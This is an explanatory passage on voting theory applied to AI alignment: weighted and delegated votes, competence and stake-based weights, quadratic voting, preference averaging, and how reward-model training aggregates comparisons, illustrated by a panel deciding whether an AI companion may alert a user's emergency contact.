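Any weight above 2.75 defeats the proposal. Organisers can also combine weights with a higher threshold. If the proposal needed two thirds of the total weight, it would fail even at a weight of 2, with 18 of the 22 votes required.

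As long as every weight is above zero, weighted majority meets all of May's conditions except anonymity, which requires that the result not depend on who casts which ballot. If people with a long-term illness have weight 3 and everyone else has weight 1, the proposal fails by 20 to 21, even though 16 people support it and nine oppose it. If a healthy supporter swapped ballots with an opponent who has a long-term illness, the headcount would be the same, but the proposal would pass by 22 to 19.

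Anyone who proposes unequal weights needs a reason to treat some voters differently. Those voters might judge better, have more at stake, or hold votes that other people delegated to them. Weights can also serve other purposes, such as reflecting how strongly voters feel or correcting an unrepresentative sample.

### Weight and voting power

A voter's *voting power* is how often her vote decides the outcome, and it need not be proportional to her weight. The *Banzhaf index* measures it by counting the winning coalitions that would lose without her. Suppose three voters have weights of 50, 49 and 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The count is three for the first voter and one for each of the others, so the voters with weights of 49 and 1 have equal power.

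| Winning coalition | Total weight | Members it needs in order to win |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | Only the voter with 50 |

The table lists five such cases. The largest voter accounts for three of them, and the voters with weights 49 and 1 account for one each. The largest voter therefore has 3/5 of the power, and the other two have 1/5 each despite their different weights.

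The *Shapley–Shubik index* is based on every possible order in which voters could join a coalition one at a time. Each voter's score is the fraction of those orders in which that voter turns the coalition from losing to winning. Here the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

Some voters have a weight but can never change a result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality* gives the example of someone with one vote facing three people with two votes each. Any two of the three can win without her, and none of them can win with her help alone. In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf criticized a county board in New York for the same problem. By his figures, three of its six members could never change a result.

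With 25 members, voting power is closer to proportional to weight. If every other member is equally likely to vote for or against, a member with weight 3 decides the outcome 26% of the time and a member with weight 1 decides it 8% of the time, a ratio of about 3.1. Under equal weights, each member decides it 16% of the time.

Members don't vote at random, however, and those with similar experience may vote together. Eight united members outvote the other 17 once each of the eight has a weight above 17/8, or 2.125. Any weight high enough to defeat the companion proposal would also let the eight win every other vote on which they agreed. That is a good reason to set weights for one question at a time rather than for the life of the panel.

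### Weighting voters by how often they are right

If a question has a correct answer and some voters find it more often than others, equal weights waste information. Nitzan and Paroush (*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, 1982) and Shapley and Grofman (*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, 1984) worked out the weights that give a group the best chance of being right. They assume that the question has two possible answers, equally likely before the vote, and that voters judge independently.

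A voter who is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds in favour of her answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so her weight should be

*w* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

| How often the voter is right | Odds | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |

Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the result. A voter who is right 90% of the time should have about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. Her odds of being right are 9 to 1, so she outvotes five such people, whose combined odds are about 7.6 to 1 (1.5⁵), but not six, whose combined odds are about 11.4 to 1. A voter who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, since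 her vote is evidence for the other answer.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof that no rule does better than the weighted majority. For any pattern of votes, the weighted majority picks the answer that makes that pattern more likely. A different rule must sometimes pick the less likely answer, so it will be wrong more often.

Suppose two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 88% of the time, and following one of the two stronger voters is right 90% of the time. Log-odds weights give each stronger voter 2.20 and each of the others 0.41. The stronger voters then decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. This method is right 93% of the time. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) gives a five-voter example with weights of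 1/3 for two voters and 1/9 for the other three, which always produce the same decisions as the log-odds weights here.

Nobody knows *p*, so organisers have to estimate it. Berend and Kontorovich consider giving each voter test questions with known answers and using the share she gets right. With few questions, this estimate can be badly wrong. Someone who is right 60% of the time gets at least eight out of ten about 17% of the time, and anyone with a perfect score gets an infinite weight. Their paper also describes a more cautious rule, in which a voter's weight is her share of correct answers minus one half. A voter who scores 90% then has only four times the weight of one who scores 60%, but this rule cannot make full use of a single outstanding voter. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) has judges score the experts, so the result depends on how well the judges can recognise competence.

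Organisers must also account for voters who are not independent. For example, copies of one AI model that always agree should together get the weight of one voter.

In the companion case, these weights could help determine whether calling the emergency contact gets users back on their medicine. Organisers could test panel members on earlier cases with known outcomes. If the 17 others were right 60% of the time and the eight with a long-term illness were right more than about 75% of the time, each of the eight would deserve a weight above 2.75. With those weights, if the 16–9 vote had been about that factual question, the better-supported answer would be no.

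### Moral expertise

Log-odds weighting assumes that the question has a correct answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems. Nitzan and Paroush also assume that all voters share a goal and differ only in their ability to work out how to reach it. It is less clear that anyone's vote deserves extra weight when the question is whether a health risk justifies breaking a confidence.

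John Stuart Mill proposed giving several votes to every educated person, because he thought the educated understood public questions better and judged them more impartially. A modern version might give medical ethicists extra votes on how the companion should behave. The argument has some force, because some people know more about the consequences of a choice, notice considerations that others miss, and are less swayed by their own interests. If moral questions have right answers, and voters find them a little more often than chance, there is no obvious reason to think that all voters find them equally often.

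But it is hard to tell who the experts are. There is no agreed set of answers to moral questions, so organisers who tested voters on cases they considered settled would partly be measuring how much the voters agreed with them. A defender of expert weights can reply that some parts of moral skill can be tested, such as whether someone gives the same verdict when two people in a case change places. Two people could still pass every such test and disagree about the companion, because one cares more about the promise and the other about the user's health.

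Brighouse and Fleurbaey's objection to giving better-informed people extra votes would hold even if expertise were easy to measure. They argue that knowing more doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests, or make them especially inclined to advance those interests. Experts can properly influence a vote by giving reasons that other voters accept, which leaves the power with those voters. They allow that extra votes for the better informed may be acceptable when everyone wants the same thing.

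They accept that people differ widely in moral competence, but a public ranking would humiliate those near the bottom. Following the philosopher David Estlund, they would use only measures of competence that organisers can defend in public, such as a minimum age for voting. Everyone above the minimum would have equal standing, and trustees would exercise some or all of the power of people below it. If children used the companion, for example, someone would have to vote in their interests.

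Humiliation is presumably less of a concern on a panel of AI models, but the lack of known correct answers is just as much of a problem. There is a good case for giving experts more weight on factual questions where voters have a record, but the case is weak on the moral part of the companion question. The panel could hear from the ethicists before it votes instead of giving them more weight.

### Weighting voters by what they have at stake

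Brighouse and Fleurbaey instead propose a *proportionality principle*, under which each person's power over a decision should be proportional to how much it affects her interests. Feeling strongly about the matter is not enough. On this view, equal votes suit a national election because citizens have roughly equal stakes in it, but where stakes differ greatly, equal votes let people with little at stake decide matters that greatly affect others.

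The principle also applies to who should vote at all. Emergency contacts should have some say because they have a stake in the companion's behaviour. People whom the decision cannot affect should have no vote, and if a matter affects only one person, she should decide it alone. Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive individual rights from this, which gives some support to letting each user choose whether her own companion may ever speak to her contact.

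They also prove a theorem about stake-based weights. Suppose that, for any two options, a voter's weight is how much the choice between them affects her interests, and that everyone votes for the option that is better for her. The weight on each side is then the total its voters would gain from winning, so the option with more weight produces the greater total benefit.

If the choice between telling and silence matters three times as much to each of the eight members with a long-term illness as to each of the others, the 20–21 result means that silence does slightly more good. The utilitarian case for simple majority that List presents assumes equal stakes, and this theorem drops that assumption. Organisers can also give a benefit more weight when it goes to someone who is badly off.

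Because this rule ranks options by their total benefit, it cannot produce a cycle. But it needs separate weights for every pair of options, and the five companion behaviours form ten pairs. Someone who takes daily medicine may have a lot at stake in whether the companion tells or stays silent, but very little in whether it asks or urges.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that organisers who can measure stakes may still need a vote, because they may know how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option is better for her. For instance, two of the eight members with a long-term illness want the companion to tell, and nobody could have learned this from their medical records.

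Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that votes should be weighted by stakes because people should have control over their own lives. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail two to one if votes are equal, but pass if votes are weighted in proportion to stakes, so everyone gets the result she cares about most. Angell and Huseby would set the weights separately for each decision, so that nobody loses influence on one question because she had a lot on another.

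They object that Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes with a theory of social justice, although voters disagree about justice and had no say in choosing the theory. This is a fair criticism of giving extra weight to the badly off. They also claim that two equally well-off people would get equal weight even if the decision affected one of them hugely and the other barely. That doesn't fit the formula in the theorem, where each person's weight is the difference the decision makes to her.

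Measuring stakes may also intrude on people's privacy, as Angell and Huseby acknowledge. To give the eight extra weight, the organisers need medical information about panel members, which is the kind of information the panel is voting on whether a companion may reveal. If the organisers rely on what members report, anyone can triple her vote by claiming to be ill. Illness is also only a rough guide to how much someone has at stake. A member with mild asthma who never uses a companion may have less at stake than a healthy member whose sister has named her as an emergency contact.

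The developer might also claim a stake, since it could lose customers over the decision. Angell and Huseby discuss a similar worry, that the rich would gain votes through their property. They reply that people with more money at stake don't necessarily have a stronger interest, and that control over one's life matters more to people who have little of it.

The organisers don't need an exact weight, because the result changes only at 2.75. But reasonable people could think the decision matters twice or five times as much to the eight as to the others, and these estimates give opposite results. The organisers should therefore choose the weight before anyone votes. Once it is fixed, members have no more reason to vote dishonestly between two options than under simple majority.

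### Delegated votes

Voters can also create unequal weights themselves. Under *delegated voting*, a member can give her vote to someone else, who then casts both. Some versions let the recipient pass on all the votes she holds, so many votes can end up with a few people. Members start out equal, since each has one vote and anyone may receive more, but they can end up casting different numbers of votes.

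Suppose 11 members of a 25-member panel delegate their votes to a doctor on the panel, who then holds 12 votes. She is one vote short of a majority, so one more delegation would let her decide alone. Even without it, she loses only if all 13 remaining members vote against her. By the Banzhaf index, she already has 99.7% of the power.

Delegation can improve decisions on factual questions by moving votes to better judges. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) uses log-odds weights as a standard for assessing methods of governance. By that standard, a doctor who is right 90% of the time, on a panel whose other members are right 60% of the time, should have about 5.4 times the weight of each of the others. If members give her their votes, the panel's accuracy rises and then falls:

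| Votes the doctor holds, of 25 | Chance that the panel is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 9 | 91% |
| 13 | 90% |

Each delegation deprives the group of one member's own useful judgment. The doctor's better judgment outweighs this loss when only a few members delegate, but further delegations do more harm than good. The loss can be greater in larger groups. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority is right about 98% of the time. If most of them gave their votes to one person who was right 90% of the time, the group would be right only 90% of the time, even though every delegator had chosen someone with better judgment than her own.

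A member may also delegate to the doctor because the doctor knows how dangerous it is to stop taking the medicine, and so hand over the moral question too. The panel could allow delegation only on factual questions, limit how many votes one member can hold, or publish the totals before the vote so that members can take their votes back.

### Choosing whose judgments an AI system learns from

AI developers already give people unequal weights when they train a system on human judgments, often without meaning to. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed an early way to make that choice explicit. Their work predates ChatGPT and concerns software that detects toxic comments. In their data, 17,280 people had rated 107,620 comments, with five raters for each comment, and raters disagreed about whether a comment was toxic 36% of the time. Ordinary training would have followed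 the majority. Their method works differently:

1. *Allocate seats.* The developer describes a jury, usually of 12, by saying how many seats go to people with particular characteristics.
2. *Predict individual ratings.* A model learns from each person's past ratings, and from the groups she belongs to, how she would rate a new comment.
3. *Draw many juries.* The software repeatedly fills the seats at random with people who fit the description. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages.
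4. *Show the disagreement.* The developer can see how the jurors split and what minimal change to the seats would reverse the verdict.

Reserving jury seats for a group works much like giving its members' votes more weight. If a jury on the companion drew its 12 jurors from the panel and reserved six seats for people with a long-term illness, support for telling would average 54%. With seven seats reserved, it would average 49%.

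Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Compared with the original data, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White raters and 31.5 times the share of non-binary raters, and they changed 14% of the classifications. This is evidence that the choice of jurors matters, but not that the new classifications were better. The jurors' predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everybody. Jurors don't hear each other's arguments and can't correct the predictions about themselves.

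Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, address the same choice for systems that include language models. They assume that people's preferences depend linearly on features of the answers, and that the system meets the same mix of questions in training and in use. Under those assumptions, ordinary training on anonymous comparisons has the same average benefits and harms for people as picking a random labeller for each question and answering as she would. A person's weight then depends on her share of the labels, so whoever recruits the labellers also sets the weights.

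Wojtowicz and colleagues would let developers set the weights openly. Developers could also set a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall, and the researchers prove that this works like giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Suppose every panel member gains or loses the same amount, and the eight with a long-term illness must, as a group, do no worse than if the companion tossed a coin between telling and staying silent. Their weight is then 2.75, and the companion's best option is to toss the coin. That would be a strange way to settle one moral question, but a floor makes more sense across many questions, because a group can lose on some and win on others.

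The researchers applied the method to the preferences of 2,387 people about language-model answers. Ordinary training and maximising total welfare both left some people worse off than random answers would have. A floor limited these losses but lowered average welfare, and protecting a few people accounted for much of the drop. These results were calculated from estimated preferences, so they don't show how an assistant trained this way would behave.

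Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and floors gains power, and they leave open who should set them. The 25 panel members could choose the weights themselves, with one vote each, before any proposal is made, but someone would still have to choose the members.

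## Counting how strongly voters feel

When organisers attach weights to people, they decide whose votes count for more. Voters could instead report how much a question matters to them. On the panel, the 16 supporters may only mildly prefer that the companion tell the emergency contact while the nine opponents find the idea intolerable, or the reverse may be true. The headcount is 16 to 9 either way. Weighting votes by strength of feeling would defeat the proposal if the opponents cared, on average, more than 16/9 (about 1.78) times as much as the supporters.

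Organisers would then need to measure how much people care. They can ask for ratings, charge voters for extra votes, or estimate strength of feeling from people's choices.

### Ratings

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) collected the ratings in *CoVal*, the dataset on which Dong and colleagues tested their veto rules. They asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how a chatbot should answer contested questions, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each of up to 20 questions, participants ranked four possible answers, then rated six criteria, such as giving arguments on both sides, from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether an answer should meet the criterion or avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which no other participant saw.

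After language models had filtered out unusable entries, 986 questions and about 15,000 criteria remained. To score an answer, the researchers take each criterion it meets and multiply the average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. They add up the results and divide by the highest achievable score. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average. Averaging can also hide conflict, because if eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, the average is 0 and the criterion doesn't affect the score, as if nobody cared about it.

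A second version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per question and counts how many an answer meets. Hitzig and colleagues admit that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

They then tested both versions on 140 of the questions with 982 people, 297 of them new to the study. For each question they saw, people ranked three answers: the original participants' favourite and two rewrites of it. They preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, and less often when the scores were close. The full version ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's average ranking, and the core version 76%. The exact sizes of the ratings therefore added nothing to the predictions once the ratings had helped to select the criteria. The test also used rankings, which show the order of people's preferences but not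 their strength. It is good evidence that the ratings point in the right direction, but not that someone who writes 10 cares twice as much as someone who writes 5.

Suppose the panel rated the companion proposal on the same scale. If the 16 supporters gave it 4 on average and the nine opponents gave it −8, the total would be 64 − 72 = −8 and the proposal would fail. A supporter who expected this would have a reason to rate it 10 instead. If everyone gave the most extreme rating on their side, the total would be 160 − 90 = 70 and the proposal would pass, as it would under simple majority.

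Using the median would remove the reward for exaggerating. But 16 of the 25 ratings are positive, so the median is positive no matter how strongly the other nine object. People in a research study presumably have less reason to exaggerate than panel members whose ratings settle the question.

### Quadratic voting

*Quadratic voting* discourages voters from exaggerating how strongly they feel. Each voter gets a budget of credits to use across several proposals, and casting *n* votes on one proposal takes *n*² credits.

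| Votes on one proposal | Total cost in credits | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

With 100 credits, a member can cast ten votes on one proposal, or five votes on each of four. Suppose the companion is one of several proposals before the panel. Its 16 supporters and three of its opponents each spend 4 credits on it and cast two votes. The six opponents with a long-term illness each spend 36 credits and cast six votes. The proposal loses 42 to 32. The six each have 64 credits left for the other proposals, while the other members each have 96.

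The argument for charging *n*² credits for *n* votes is that people will then buy votes in proportion to how much they care about the result. Suppose an extra vote has a small chance *p* of changing the result, and winning is worth *v* credits to a voter. An extra vote is then worth *pv* credits to her, and she keeps buying until the next one costs more than that. The *n*th vote costs 2*n* − 1 credits, so she buys roughly *pv*/2 votes. Someone who cares three times as much buys three times as many, so the side with more at stake in total wins.

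If every vote cost the same, the people who cared most would have no reason to stop buying. If *n* votes cost *n*³ credits, someone who cared three times as much as another voter would buy only about 1.7 times as many votes. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, reports a proof by Lalley and Weyl that only the quadratic rule gives an efficient result however voters' values are distributed. The proof assumes that voters take the price of influence as given, and using *p* here makes the same assumption.

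The argument also requires credits to have another use. If the companion were the only proposal, members would lose nothing by spending all their credits on it. All 25 would cast ten votes each, and the proposal would pass by 160 to 90.

Quadratic voting handles differences in what people want better than differences in what they know. *Toward Web 4.0* also describes work by Benhaim and colleagues on proposals that would leave everyone better off or everyone worse off, where some voters know more than others about which outcome to expect. The rising cost of each extra vote can lead the better-informed voters to abstain, and quadratic voting can then do worse than a rule under which every vote costs the same. Weighting voters by how often they have been right is therefore more promising for the question of whether calling the emergency contact gets users back on their medicine.

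### Collusion and unequal budgets

Each extra vote on a proposal takes more credits than the last, so people can cast more votes in total by spreading their credits across proposals. Suppose one member cares only about the companion and another only about a proposal on advertising. Acting alone, each uses 100 credits to cast ten votes on her own proposal. If they agree to cast seven votes each on both proposals, each member uses 98 credits and each proposal gets 14 votes, which makes the two members appear to care more than they do.

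A member could also pay others to vote her way, or open several accounts. A hundred credits buy ten votes in one account but 20 if she splits them equally among four. *Toward Web 4.0* cites numerical examples in which quadratic voting resists bribery less well than voting at a constant price, and warns that AI agents can create accounts cheaply. Organisers of a 25-member panel can check who the members are, but would find it harder to stop private agreements. Organisers of a large online vote would also have to verify identities.

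If people paid for votes with money, the rich would have more influence, since a given sum matters less to them. Giving everyone equal credits avoids this, but some online organisations give votes to holders of digital tokens, who may own very different amounts. Suppose five of the 25 panel members hold 400 tokens each and the other 20 hold 25 each. If each token gave one vote, the five would have 80% of the votes. Under the quadratic rule, members who spent all their tokens would cast the square root of that number in votes. The five would then cast 20 votes each and the others five each, which would reduce the five members' share to half.

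The Inclusive.AI project made a similar comparison in experiments on AI policy. *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI* describes randomised online experiments with 235 people, including people with disabilities and people from the Global South. Participants discussed and voted on questions about AI, such as how an image generator should handle stereotypes. The researchers varied the voting method (ranking or quadratic voting) and the distribution of tokens (equal or split 20/80).

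*Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024) used the same platform with 114 people for questions about how AI should interpret political videos. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the voting method was fair and whether voting power was distributed equitably. These ratings can show whether people accept a voting rule, but testing whether quadratic votes reflect strength of feeling would require a separate measure of how much each participant cared.

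### Averaging learned preferences

Software can also estimate people's priorities from the choices they make. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked whom it should spare. It has four steps:

1. *Collect choices.* About 1.3 million people made 18.3 million choices between two outcomes.
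2. *Model each person.* For each person, the software estimates how much weight she gives to 23 features, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features, and the larger the difference between two scores, the more likely she is to choose the higher one.
3. *Average.* The software averages everyone's weights. It does so in advance, because a car in an emergency has only a split second.
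4. *Decide.* The car scores the outcomes still open to it with the averaged weights and picks the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in the last step. Under a single model of this kind, every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule selects the highest-scoring outcome, either alone or in a tie. But averaging the voters' weights is itself a way of combining their votes, so it has already settled their disagreement before that step.

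The system has no direct information about how strongly people feel. It assumes that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random error, so it gives larger weights to people who choose consistently. Someone who always spares the larger group pulls the average further than someone who usually does, even if the second person agonises over each choice.

In 3,000 test cases, the averaged weights picked the Borda winner of the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This shows averaging is a good shortcut, but not that the individual models are accurate. The average participant made only about 14 choices. In a simulation with ten features, learned models led to the right group decision 84.3% of the time after 30 choices per voter and 92.4% after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 choices may be too few, and that features such as gender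 and profession perhaps should not affect who lives.

They are more confident about a related project with a food charity in Pittsburgh. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom made up to 100 choices each. The resulting models predicted the voters' choices with about 90% accuracy.

### What averaging gives a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what the averaging step does in a population of two groups, where everyone within a group has the same preferences. To apply their analysis to the panel, suppose its 16 supporters care only about the user's health and its nine opponents care only about keeping confidences. Written as weights on health and confidentiality, their preferences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the panel's average is (0.64, 0.36).

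Suppose that in one case, telling the contact would improve the user's health by 3 units and reduce confidentiality by 4 units. The averaged score for telling is 0.64 × 3 − 0.36 × 4 = 0.48, so the companion tells. If confidentiality fell by 6 units instead, the score would be −0.24 and the companion would stay silent. The nine therefore get their way when the loss they care about is more than 1.78 times the gain the 16 care about.

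To find how often that happens, Feffer and colleagues draw each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. They assume that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. The groups then disagree about a share of cases equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180°. Of these disputes, the minority wins the share

(angle between the average and the majority's arrow) ÷ (angle between the two groups' arrows).

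In the example, the average lies 29.4° from the majority's arrow and the groups are 90° apart, so the minority wins 29.4/90, or about 33% of disputes. It makes up 36% of the panel. The gap grows as the groups' values move further apart:

| Angle between the groups | Cases they disagree about | Disputes the nine win |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 35% |
| 90° | 50% | 33% |
| 120° | 67% | 28% |
| 150° | 83% | 19% |
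| 170° | 94% | 7% |

The average lies 36% of the way along the straight line between the two arrow tips. A step along this line changes the direction more near the middle, where the line is closest to the point where the arrows start, than near either end. The first 36% of the line therefore covers less than 36% of the angle.

If the panel took a separate majority vote on every case, the nine would win no disputes. Averaging lets them win some, in the cases where they have the most at stake relative to the majority. Feffer and colleagues' result is stronger evidence that averaging is not proportional than that it is no better than simple majority voting. But a minority that disagrees with the majority about nearly everything, and so probably most needs protection, gets very little from averaging.

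*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) found similar evidence in data from the Moral Machine. It treated countries as voters and chose options that the countries disagreed about. Over 100 decisions, the averaged model performed much like a rule that picks the option most countries put first, which suggests that the model favours majority opinion.

### When groups misreport their preferences

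These figures apply when people report their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can choose a report that puts the average exactly where it wants, whatever the minority reports.

In the 90° example, the nine report (0, 1). The 16 can report (0.83, −0.56), as if they thought breaking a confidence was good in itself. Their negative weight on confidentiality cancels the nine's positive weight, so the average is (0.53, 0), which depends only on health. The companion then follows the majority in every dispute. This is an equilibrium because the majority already has everything it wants and the nine cannot turn the average closer to their view by changing their report.

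Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins all disputes in every equilibrium where each group settles on one report, but such an equilibrium doesn't always exist. A minority with share α can turn the average at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)) away from the majority's report, or about 34° for the nine. When the groups are at least 146° apart (180° − 34°), one side can always gain by changing its report, so the reports never settle. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members need not coordinate for these results to hold, as long as they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

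Misreporting is probably harder in practice than in this model, where people can just state their weights. A visitor to the Moral Machine would have to distort one choice after another, with little idea of what 1.3 million others had chosen. The risk of misreporting is greater on a panel of 25 whose members know each other's views.

Two alternatives remove the reward for lying. The system could take the median of each weight separately, but the 16 outnumber the nine, so the median would always be the majority's weight. Or it could draw one member at random and use her preferences, which would give the nine their proportional 36% on average. But a single draw for all cases leaves a great deal to chance, and with a new draw for each case, the companion could treat two users in the same position differently.

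### How training on comparisons counts votes

Developers of language models usually fit one reward model to everyone's combined choices, which, as Halpern and colleagues explain, amounts to a Borda count under idealised conditions. The standard method assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the difference between the two responses' scores. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted rate of beating a randomly drawn alternative matches its actual rate. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted rate, the scores rank the responses by their actual rates, which are their Borda scores.

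The panel's rankings of five companion behaviours, from the discussion of the proportional veto, give these results:

| Behaviour | How often members prefer it to a random alternative | Majority contests won, of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling | 67% | 4 |
| Asking | 65% | 2 |
| Warning | 60% | 3 |
| Urging | 46% | 1 |
| Silence | 12% | 0 |

Telling is polarising, since 16 members rank it first and six rank it last. It beats every alternative in a majority vote, but its Borda score is only slightly higher than asking's. If three of the 16 members who rank telling first ranked asking second instead of third, asking would lead by 68% to 67%. If the developer replaced the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, training would follow Copeland's rule, and telling would still win all four contests.

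The choice between Borda and Copeland can matter a great deal for a polarising response. Under Borda, every low ranking lowers its score, however large the majority that likes it. Under Copeland, a 16–9 victory counts the same as a 25–0 victory, so the six last-place rankings have no effect. Borda gives minorities more influence, but it risks favouring bland answers over distinctive ones that many people love. Training then shifts the AI system towards high-scoring responses, sometimes very strongly, so a small difference in scores can become a large difference in behaviour.

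Borda doesn't reliably measure intensity. It gives an option more points over another when more options lie between them, and the number in between depends on which responses the developer happened to include. If the developer adds a near-copy of urging that every member ranks just below the original, asking now beats a random alternative 70% of the time and telling 66%, although nobody has changed her mind. Halpern and colleagues note that language models produce many versions of the same answer, and they describe a correction that gives a response less weight when many others are like it.

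Real reward models are less flexible than the theorem assumes. They score responses by features that many responses share, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a model ranks one response above another even though every person prefers the other. The Borda result therefore indicates what training tends towards but does not exactly describe any particular system.

Comparisons reveal little about strength of feeling, even with unlimited data. If half of all people choose each of two responses, they may all be indifferent, or they may be two camps that each find the other's choice intolerable. Choices also reveal less about strength of feeling when people reliably choose what they prefer. Under the standard model, someone who favours a response by 3 units picks it 95% of the time, and someone who favours it by 30 units does so practically every time, so a tenfold difference in feeling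 changes the data by at most five percentage points.

Some of the missing information may be recoverable. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed across the population. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Comparing one person's intensity with another's

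Adding up ratings assumes that a 10 means the same thing to everyone. One member may save it for matters of life and death, while another gives it to anything she likes. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, so anyone who compares them relies on a value judgment.

This seems too strong for ordinary life. If one member would lose sleep over the companion's behaviour and another finds the question mildly interesting, most people would agree that the first cares more. Rough comparisons like this are sometimes enough. The panel's result changes when its opponents care 1.78 times as much as its supporters, so organisers who were sure the opponents cared ten times as much would not need a precise figure. But they could not use a rough comparison to defend a decision that depended on whether the ratio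 was 1.5 or 2.

Organisers can avoid comparing how strongly different people feel by giving everyone the same budget of credits, or by rescaling each person's ratings to have the same spread. Neither method shows that people care equally. A member who cares deeply about every proposal gets the same 100 credits as one who barely cares about any. Equal budgets are a principle of fairness, much like one person, one vote, and organisers should defend them on that basis.

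Moral convictions are also hard to score. Someone who thinks breaking a confidence is always wrong may believe that no benefit could justify it, but the scale stops at −10. Without a limit, she could outvote any number of people. Strong feelings don't prove that a voter is right or has much at stake. Some people feel strongly about matters that will never affect them, and others have learned to expect so little that they report only mild objections to being treated badly.

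A person may also be unable to compare her own values. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of choosing between saving one's mother and saving 1,000 people. Someone facing this choice may have no settled preference, but forcing her to choose makes her appear to have one. On a rating scale she might write 0, as an indifferent person would. In the paper's simulations, letting people say they are undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately. A ballot on the companion could offer "I am torn" and "I don't mind" as separate answers, so that panel members who are torn aren't mistaken for indifferent ones.

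Flanigan and Si also point out that some values concern a whole pattern of decisions. A member who wants the companion to treat all users alike cannot say what it should do for one user without knowing what it does for the others. She cannot express that concern by rating a single case, however strongly she holds it.

Counting how strongly voters feel works best when the same people vote on many questions, because each voter then mainly compares her own concerns with one another. She can tell whether the companion matters more to her than a proposal on advertising, and everyone has agreed to equal voting budgets, which set how much say each person has overall. A single vote on the companion depends entirely on comparing one member's conviction with another's. Until we can reliably check such comparisons, a headcount is easier to defend for that vote, even though it leaves out how strongly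 members feel, which matters.

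## Comparing a panel's vote with a wider vote

A developer that lets a panel of 25 decide how its companion behaves will want to know whether the wider public would have decided the same way. The *aggregate result* is the combined vote of that larger population. In the companion example, it is 54% support for the proposal among the 1,000 people surveyed, compared with 64% on the panel. The ten-point gap could come from a real difference of opinion, a difference in how the organisers asked the question, or chance in who sat on the panel.

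### Putting the same question to both groups

"May the companion alert someone who can help?" and "May the companion reveal what a user told it in confidence?" describe the same proposal but would probably get different answers, so the panel and the wider voters need the same wording. Organisers worried about a phrase's effect can give each version to a random half of the survey's respondents and see whether the results differ by close to ten points.

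Both groups must also have the same options. Suppose the panel had to vote yes or no while the survey also offered "not sure", and 100 of the 460 people who didn't support the proposal chose that. Support is then 54% of everyone surveyed but 60% of those who took a side (540 of 900), and only the second figure is comparable with the panel's. Both groups also need to know the default. Survey respondents who don't know that the companion currently keeps confidences may think they are designing a new product and that no existing promise would be broken.

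Each group should vote before it sees the other's result, since knowing how others voted can change people's answers. Organisers should also write down beforehand which threshold, measures and weights they will use. Otherwise they can try several combinations afterwards and report the one under which the panel and the public agree.

### The gap on one proposal

The simplest measure is the difference in support, here 64 − 54 = 10 percentage points. It needs an *interval*, a range of values consistent with the data, because another 25 people drawn the same way would have voted somewhat differently.

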